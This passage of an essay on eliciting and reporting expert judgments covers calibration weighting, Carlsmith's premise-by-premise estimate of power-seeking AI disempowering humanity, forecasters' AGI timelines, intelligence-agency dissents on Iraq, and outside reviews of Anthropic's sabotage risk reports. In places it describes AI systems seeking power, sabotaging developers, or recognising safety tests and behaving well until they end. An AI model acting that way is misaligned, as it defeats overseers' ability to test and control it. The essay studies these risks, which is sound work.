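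The published version of their work, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, also measures errors in best guesses, using 530 experts and 580 test questions. The simplest method combines the experts' medians with equal weights. Pooling their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result cuts that method's error by 46 percent, and adding performance weights brings the total reduction to 65 percent. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts how unsure they are and using their answers, which an organiser can do without test questions.

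An example in the magazine Resources shows the same pattern. The organisers asked 48 experts how many of a set of samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The mean of the experts' medians was 553. Pooling their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286, with a 90 percent range from 1 to 4,769. Performance weights gave 230, with a range from 60 to 350. Most of the improvement in the best guess again came from pooling distributions, but the equal-weighted range was too wide to be of much use. Because its answer was known, the question probably helped set the weights, so it isn't an independent test of them.

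Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some specialists reject the classical model and that equal weights often do well for best guesses. They base their case for performance weights on estimates of uncertainty. Cooke helped produce much of the evidence for these weights. Researchers have also publicly debated the ice-sheet work. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied to two researchers who had proposed another way of combining the judgments in an earlier study.

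The most serious doubt is whether skill on the test questions carries over to the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that it does when the two sets of questions differ in kind. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. This raises doubts about the ice-sheet study, which used scores on percentile questions to weight all the experts' answers, including those about how quantities vary together.

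Hanea and Nane would like to know whether the two kinds of weights lead to different decisions, but they don't think anyone can find out at present. For a single decision, though, an analyst can calculate the estimate with each set of weights. At the port, a weighted estimate would change the choice between the wall and doing nothing only if it were above 30 percent.

### What could serve as a test for AI catastrophe?

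According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions concern the same subject as the study and ask about results that will come out soon after the experts answer. The next best questions ask about past results from the same subject that the experts haven't seen, or upcoming results from a neighbouring subject. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Test questions should also have the same format as the study's main questions. The usual advice was to include eight to ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

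Parts of an AI risk model meet these conditions. The SaferAI panel estimated how many ransomware attacks criminals attempt and how much damage each one does. An organiser could ask the same experts for percentiles on figures that insurers or police will publish in the next few months. The panel also disagreed most about the number of attacks and the damage, so weights could make a real difference.

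If a panel of nine did as well on such a test as the experts in the pre-2006 studies, only two or three would score above 0.05 and be kept. Two people could then decide the pooled estimate, and readers would have good reason to ask who they were.

The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to test. The classical model is built for quantities measured in units such as centimetres or dollars. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane report that few studies have applied it and that it needs many more test questions. They advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one study. An organiser could instead ask for the date of the first catastrophe, which is a quantity, but an expert who thinks there will probably never be one can't give a median date.

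Testing experts' estimates of very small probabilities takes a very large number of questions. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, another gives each of them 0.1 percent, and none of the events happens. That outcome had a 37 percent chance on the first expert's estimates and a 90 percent chance on the second's, so it is weak evidence against either. With about 300 such events, the chance that none would happen falls below 5 percent on the first expert's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had only 38 scored questions, across all subjects, after three years.

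Organisers could weight experts by their accuracy on AI questions that resolve quickly, such as scores on benchmarks or the number of security incidents involving AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's monthly surveys will supply many such questions. But someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether AI will kill millions of people, and in the tournament near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Weights based on these questions would make a long-term estimate look better tested than it is.

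One compromise would be to weight experts by performance on steps that can be tested, such as estimating the number of ransomware attacks, and to show their answers separately for the other steps. This works if each step has its own published estimate. It is harder if the analyst wants to follow one expert through the whole model, as the SaferAI team did, because each expert then has a single weight for all the steps. An expert who earned a high weight by estimating attack counts well would keep it when estimating how much more damage a future AI could help attackers do.

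## AI risk estimates published under the forecaster's name

The SaferAI team followed each expert's judgment through a whole risk model, but its readers could not. Readers can trace a judgment this way when an expert publishes every step of an estimate under their own name. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) published each step of his estimate of the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His employer, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, then asked other people for their own probabilities at each step and published most of the responses with the respondents' names.

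### Six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises. He gives each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply them without treating them as independent:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
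| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
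| Catastrophe: that loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40 percent is therefore his estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity if it has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance that it will do so. He compares damage on that scale to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

Joe Carlsmith rounds his estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI to 5 percent and would add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he describes the numbers as his own rough and unstable views, not Open Philanthropy's.

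In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, but the note he added gives only the new total. Doubling his probability that alignment is difficult, from 40 to 80 percent, would produce that total. So would raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 percent of its value. A reader who disagrees with the new estimate therefore can't tell which premise to dispute.

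### Where the reviewers part ways

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, ten of them under the reviewer's name. An academic economist also wrote one but did not want it made public in this form. These are the named reviewers' probabilities, with Carlsmith's for comparison:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
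|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
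| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

(Soares replaced the last five premises with two of his own and gave each 95 percent.)

The median of the ten overall estimates is about 6 percent, so a panel number would have looked like an endorsement of Carlsmith's 5.

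Kokotajlo's estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, yet they almost agree on timelines, and both give the last premise 98 percent. They differ mainly on alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's, and on disempowerment, where it is 190 times as high. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard and society to respond badly to warnings. Thorstad doubted that permanent disempowerment was plausible and wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power to achieve them. Because they already agree that powerful AI is coming soon, further evidence of this should do little to narrow the gap between their estimates. Neither a list of overall estimates nor a pooled figure would show where they disagree.

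Two reviewers, Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the overall risk at 2 percent, but for opposite reasons. Wallace assigns 10 percent to timelines and 95 percent to high-impact failures, while the engineer assigns them 90 and 10 percent. If someone built the AI systems in question tomorrow and nothing else changed, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's to only about 2.5 percent.

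The premise-by-premise answers would show all this without names, but names also let readers look for the longer argument behind a number. A reader puzzled by Thorstad's one in a thousand for alignment difficulty can turn to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which sets out five problems with mathematical results that other researchers have used to support instrumental convergence. *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares, 2021) includes Carlsmith's replies alongside Soares's objections.

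### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Kokotajlo and Soares both worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100 percent, so each extra premise lowers the product. If someone never goes above 90 percent, their total can be at most 81 percent with two premises and 53 percent with six. Reviewers may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. The fifth premise, for example, is judged on the assumption that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite efforts to prevent it, which is a reason to expect later efforts to fail too.

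Kokotajlo's figures are consistent with this worry. Multiplied together, they give 44 percent, but his overall estimate is 65 percent. The difference could also come from catastrophes that the premises leave out, since Carlsmith acknowledges that the product of the premises' probabilities is only a lower bound.

Soares thought the argument should start from survival, which requires several things to go right. If three things must go right and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, humanity has a 51 percent chance of surviving. Lifland similarly would have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, because asking only how to avoid catastrophe can make the default outcome look safe. He gave 30 percent for Carlsmith's six premises together and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

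Carlsmith had anticipated some of these objections and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. But he points out that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many separate things have to happen. His reviewers' answers don't show which method is more accurate, but they do show that the choice makes a large difference to at least one person's estimate.

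### The same premises put to superforecasters

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports a survey in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their median probability for all six together was 1 percent. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 percent), which concern whether people would build such systems and whether alignment would be hard. They gave much lower probabilities than he had to the last three (25, 5 and 40 percent), which concern what would follow.

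Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the group's overall figure. Pooling the estimates for each premise separately loses the connection between each person's answers, as it does for the steps of a cyberattack.

Because of the last premise, the total can also reflect disagreement about ethics. Carlsmith thinks that whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If he adopted the superforecasters' 40 percent for this premise and kept his other answers, his overall estimate would fall from 5 percent to about 2 percent without any change in what he expects to happen.

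The public spreadsheet identifies the superforecasters by number and links to their written reviews where available. Carlsmith found that one person had answered under two definitions of a key term, which distorted the median, so he averaged the two answers. Another appeared to have answered 0.01 percent to several questions, although entries such as "No answer" and "Well below .5%" would have matched the written review. Carlsmith needed each person's answers and reasons to correct these entries, but not their names.

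Carlsmith did not change his estimate much. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions. Still, the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### One forecaster's dates from 2018 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the more pessimistic reviewers, later worked together at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and far surpasses humans by early 2028. The project publishes each author's forecasts individually and keeps them separate from the results of its mathematical model.

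AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the authors' past medians for the arrival of AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median has moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Basis or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
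| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by then |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Shortened after he joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and a colleague's work on the gap between benchmarks and real tasks |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

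(The last date comes from subtracting the 1.5-year change announced in April from his January median of December 2030.)

The list combines forecasts of somewhat different events. A point of no return could come before or after AGI, and the November 2023 entry refers to the automation of 99 percent of remote jobs. Outsiders can still check parts of the list. For example, the median of 2030 that Kokotajlo gave in his review of Carlsmith's report fits the entries from that time.

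AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision in more detail. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought AI would have to manage three-year tasks before it could fully automate coding, but he lowered this to one-year tasks after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

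In a later update, AI Futures Project describes how three authors adjusted one model's results. Kokotajlo moved the date for automated coding one month earlier. Lifland wanted to move it later because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. A single project forecast would have hidden these judgments.

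The separate forecasts aren't independent, though. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher for one of his estimates. He was encouraged that three ways of running the model gave similar dates, but the authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### What naming added to error-finding

The project published its model, so outsiders could find errors in its calculations. A pseudonymous critic found several mistakes in the version released with *AI 2027*. The project agreed to fix most of them and paid him $500, but rejected his central objections. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. The critic needed the model to find the mistakes but didn't need the forecasters' personal estimates, though knowing whom to contact probably helped. In July 2025 Lifland moved his own AGI median from 2031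 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Because the project published signed forecasts alongside the model's output, readers could also check whether the authors' judgment improved on the model. The first model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's median was 2030 because he suspected unknown errors. He now thinks the later date looks better, though this is his own assessment and nobody can score the forecast yet.

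Attributing a forecast to a named person can also lead to mistakes. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* relayed a Guardian story that Kokotajlo now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian and others had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based figure in the new one. The two can differ by years even within one forecast. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, and 2029 and 2030 10 percent each, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030.

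The journalists had also treated the dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's inputs. Because the project kept a record of each author's views, it could correct both errors. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs, since readers would assume they were his anyway.

Publishing the forecasts separately did not reveal that they rested on different assumptions. The project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for possible slowdowns such as government intervention, but some authors had assumed there would be none. Readers comparing the authors' dates may therefore have mistaken a difference in assumptions for a disagreement about AI. Since that later 2026 update, all the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

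### Grading past predictions

The launch post *Introducing AI 2027* cites Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast up to 2026, much of which turned out to be right. He was wrong about the timing of US restrictions on chip exports, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. A volunteer on the project graded the forecast. The record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading, but little evidence of how accurate his estimates of catastrophe are.

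The project also grades *AI 2027* itself. In April 2026 it judged events to be moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and the later update raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that increase may come from changes in the grading. The project had dropped older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025, and had started to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

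The authors report several failed predictions. China was predicted to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026 but had not done so, and leading US companies were less secure than predicted. The largest numerical error was in public concern about AI, although the authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. The prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind America's was close to a later estimate of seven months. The range of 70 to 90 percent depends on which measures the authors include and how they combine them, so outsiders would have to repeat the grading with their own choices to see how robust the range is.

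### Group names and partial names

Samotsvety, a forecasting group that included Lifland, published a pooled AI risk estimate of 25 percent. A reader asked why this was about ten times the figure on the forecasting site Metaculus. Another reader defended the group by citing Lifland's strong individual record on Metaculus and assuming that the other members were comparably good. Readers could not test that assumption from the group's name alone.

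The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary of the results, gives no names but reports that the highest answers, 60 to 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Colleagues might well guess who they are, and since the three work at the same university, they may have influenced one another. Others put the risk low. A third group, which a median would leave out, said that too little is known to give an estimate.

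### Who is willing to sign, and what they are estimating

People who agree to publish a signed estimate may differ from those who don't. Carlsmith's two anonymous reviewers both gave low overall figures, 2 percent and less than 0.001 percent. Adding them to the ten named reviewers lowers the median from about 6 percent to less than 3, so a rule that every reviewer must be named would have doubled the panel number. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, however. Evidence from Federal Reserve transcripts suggests that signing can also change what someone says. Carlsmith also warns of bias in his own estimate, because he chose to work on existential risk and most of the people he discusses it with are worried about it too.

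Named estimates often refer to different outcomes and periods. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists several prominent people's p(doom), an informal name for their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures run from "more than 0" for OpenAI's Sam Altman to over 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. None has a deadline, so a reader can't tell whether two people who appear to disagree are answering the same question.

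Restating an estimate can change the period it covers, even if the original was carefully dated. Shendruk quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The same month, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described AI researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" in their warnings, a phrase that could mean one in a billion.

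### Does a signed probability carry any authority?

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published on 3 October 2026, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He says that he isn't claiming precision and that the figure reflects how many fundamental questions remain open. He uses it to support an immediate pause in AI development.

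Shendruk argues that when a well-known expert gives a number like this, the expert's reputation substitutes for data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. They argue that a probability's authority comes only from the method that produced it. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

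Narayanan and Kapoor find no method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI other than subjective judgment. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to work from. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that subjective forecasts may be useful in research or private decisions. They object to governments using them to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes the public an explanation that reasonable people could accept. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

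On this view, Irving's figure adds nothing to his arguments that a government could use. If 50 percent mainly expresses uncertainty, someone equally uncertain could divide the future into extinction, survival without control and survival with control, and arrive at 33 percent. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to defend because he explains each premise, and a critic can reject his 40 percent for disempowerment without rejecting the rest. But each of his six numbers is still a judgment. Breaking the estimate into premises opens his reasoning to challenge, but neither that nor pooling many such judgments would supply the validated method that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

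Although Cotra (2026) is concerned about AI, she accepts much of this in *Science and speculation*. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true, because rules that everyone can check protect against bias. She expects that policymakers who relaxed those rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write sensible AI regulation. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk and about the danger of waiting. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus, and Cotra thinks there may not be that much time with AI.

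She illustrates the problem with two studies by METR, which tests AI systems. The first found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to repeat that study with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI.

Arrhenius is an imperfect precedent. He had a physical calculation that others could check, which Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI. People also remember him because he was right, while many equally speculative warnings have been forgotten. Cotra's reply therefore supports acting before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular percentage. She hopes that researchers can still build a consensus quickly, partly by seeing whose predictions prove more accurate. To compare accuracy, they need forecasts that they can trace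 to the same person over several years, on questions that will be settled long before anyone could observe a catastrophe.

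## Dissents recorded beside a group conclusion

Groups that have to issue one conclusion can still record dissents beside it. US intelligence agencies did this in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and later inquiries could compare the objections with the evidence.

### What the agencies wrote in 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2004 report, explains that in September 2002, during a debate about military action, senators asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never devoted an estimate to that subject, and they finished this one within weeks.

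The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) gives the majority's view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies thought Iraq had started rebuilding its nuclear programme around December 1998, when UN inspectors left.

Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. All the agencies, including those that disagreed about the tubes' purpose, accepted that about 25,000 centrifuges based on tubes of this size could make roughly two weapons' worth of highly enriched uranium a year.

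The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented under its own name. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get the means to build them, but it did not find a compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full programme. The majority estimated that Iraq would have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, unless it obtained the nuclear material abroad. The bureau declined to predict when Iraq might have one, so there was no second estimate to average with the majority's.

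The bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. Energy Department technical experts had judged them poorly suited to centrifuges. The bureau also pointed to the very large quantities Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes, and how little it had done to hide the purchases.

The Energy Department itself took a third position, which the key judgments give in a single sentence in brackets:

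| | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Yes | Probably not |
| State Department bureau | Not shown | Probably not |

The Energy Department agreed with the majority on the conclusion but with the State Department on the main evidence. As with the reviewers of Carlsmith's six premises, the disagreement is visible in the answers to each step but not in the overall conclusion.

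However, the bureau said it accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment on the tubes, so their two objections count as somewhat less than two separate opinions. If the dissenters had not been named, their objections would have looked like stronger evidence than they were.

The first paragraph of the key judgments referred to the bureau's main dissent, but another of its objections was much harder to find. On page 24, the estimate relayed a foreign government's report that Niger planned to send uranium to Iraq. The bureau called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this appeared on page 84, at the end of a dissent about aluminium tubes.

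### What the public read

Within days, the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified key judgments begin, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction programs". The white paper begins with the same claim but leaves out "We judge that", so the public read an assessment as a fact.

According to the white paper, all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. It also said that some experts thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but it didn't name the two departments or give their reasons. A reader could not know that "some" included the Energy Department's technical experts. The reported agreement also did not cover the main dispute, which was about whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme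 rather than whether it wanted a bomb.

Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on an estimate. The paper therefore did not begin as a summary of the estimate. But the final version could have included the agencies' dissents, because the CIA issued it after the agencies had written them down.

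Later documents also left out some of the dissents. Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration omitted the bureau's objection about African uranium. Officials making the case for war played down both departments' doubts about the tubes.

The senators who had asked for the estimate could read the dissents, but Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002 and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. No one can know whether a franker white paper would have changed the decision. The bureau objected only to the nuclear case. The key judgments contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a senator who agreed with the bureau on every point would still have read that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

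### What the dissents made possible later

The White House released the key judgments, including the bureau's dissent, in July 2003. A year later, the Senate committee found that the intelligence did not support the majority's conclusion about the nuclear programme. Excerpts in OnTheIssues' *Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* show that the committee explicitly sided with the State Department. It also concluded that the available information indicated the tubes were meant for rockets.

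Because the agencies had separated their objections, readers can match the committee's findings to particular claims. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but had accepted a conclusion that the intelligence didn't support. The bureau had the better position on both questions. If the agencies had published only a group probability that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, the inquiry could have shown that the figure was too high, but the figure alone would not have shown which piece of evidence had misled them.

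A bureau that routinely doubts its colleagues will sometimes be right, so one success doesn't show whether its analysts had better judgment or were only more cautious. To tell the difference, a reader would need their dissents from many estimates, including those where the majority turned out to be correct.

The dissents didn't help readers spot the error that the agencies shared. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A reader can't tell from the key judgments whether every agency was convinced that these weapons existed or whether some analysts had doubts that were not recorded.

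### How the UN panel reports disagreement

The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. It has no clause on votes, minority views or dissent.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, presents the panel's first findings and describes the panel's task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". It names all 40 members, but its findings don't attribute a dissent to any of them. A disclaimer says the report represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

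The disclaimer covers the whole report, whereas the 2002 estimate distinguished between what "all agencies" and "most agencies" believed. It resembles the disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an earlier group, the UN AI Advisory Body, which claimed a "majority consensus". A majority of 40 people is at least 21, and "broad" presumably means more than that, but the report gives no number.

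An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the panel for smoothing over its disagreements despite its mandate. The criticism is fair, but the article misquotes the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording would be true whether all 40 members agreed with every sentence or 15 of them rejected the chapter on losing control of AI, and readers have no way to tell which is the case.

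Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, told reporters that findings needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She presented this rule as caution. It should keep out claims that only a few members believe, but readers can't see what was left out or whether dissenting members wanted a stronger or weaker warning. It also doesn't protect against a mistake that most members make. Most of the agencies in 2002 supported the nuclear judgment, so it might well have met this standard, while the State Department's dissent would not have.

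The panel reports disagreements among other researchers in varying detail. On whether AI has interfered with elections, it writes that some experts see interference in recent cases and others contest this, but it doesn't identify the experts on either side or set out their arguments.

The United Nations report is more useful on the economic research. In cautious forecasts, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in others it raises economic output by 5 to 7 percent over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The report cites the studies and attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI and how many new kinds of work appear. Readers can look up each forecast and challenge its assumptions, but the report doesn't show where the panel's own members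 disagree.

The report also lists subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. For example, AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but how much this raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic remains poorly understood. The panel would have equal reason to write this whether all 40 members were unsure or 20 were confident that the risk is small and 20 that it is large. A list of evidence gaps therefore can't replace a record of dissent.

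### Named contributors and shared sources

Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), another large review of the science, lists its contributors and their affiliations, which include universities, think tanks and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. As with the MIT panel's 188 authors, readers can see from the list who took part but not who agreed with which conclusion.

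This matters more because the two reports are connected. Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites that report for several important claims, including that society relies largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe. Someone who finds the same claim in both reports may think two panels reached it separately. If a contributor to the safety report had published an objection to that claim, the UN panel could have cited the objection too. Without a published objection, a disputed judgment can look more settled each time another report repeats it.

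### Outside reviews of a developer's own conclusions

An AI company that assesses the risk of its own systems has a conflict of interest. Anthropic has responded by letting the testing organisation METR review some of its risk reports and publish its findings.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether the company's AI systems might act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by METR and one by two Anthropic staff members.

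Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of a more than 10 percent risk of extinction later made headlines, was one of the report's internal reviewers. His estimate doesn't conflict with the report's reassuring conclusion, because the report covers Anthropic's models of summer 2025 and some successors, while his estimate covers all AI over ten years. But a reader could easily mistake the conclusion about one company's current systems for a reassuring view of AI in general.

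METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on both the public text and the unredacted drafts, agreed with the pilot report's overall assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed further analysis. A reviewer who asks for more analysis is questioning the argument, but does not necessarily think the risk is higher. The Energy Department was in a similar position in 2002, when it accepted the majority's conclusion but not its main evidence.

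METR has also published its reviews of both the February version of the Opus 4.6 report and the March revision, with an appendix on how they differ. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. METR advised readers to use its original review, which assessed the text as Anthropic first submitted it.

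That advice keeps readers from being misled. If a company fixes the weak points before publication and the reviewer then assesses only the improved text, readers see a sound argument and a favourable review but don't learn how good the company's judgment was before someone else checked it. If readers can compare the two versions, they serve the same purpose as the first and second rounds of a Delphi study.

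As an outside reviewer, METR saw material that the public can't see, so readers have to trust its judgment of the redacted parts. The phrase "very low" is also imprecise. A company that means one in a thousand and a reviewer who means one in fifty could both agree to that wording, although their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

### What each form of dissent tells a reader

Suppose a panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3.5 percent, and one member puts it at 90 percent. If the panel writes only that experts disagree about the size of the risk, readers can't tell whether the dissenting member said 90 percent or 6 percent.

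The panel could instead report that a minority considers a catastrophe more likely than not. Readers would then know the direction and rough size of the disagreement, but not whether the minority was one person or twelve, or what it knew. The white paper's statement that "some" experts thought the tubes were for conventional weapons had this weakness.

A panel member could explain in a signed dissent that the panel expects safety tests to reveal dangerous behaviour, but that she expects AI systems to recognise the tests and behave well until they are over. Researchers could investigate that claim even if the dissent were anonymous, because most of a dissent's value lies in its reasons. Similarly, the Senate committee could check the quantities of tubes that Iraq had ordered, regardless of who had first mentioned them.

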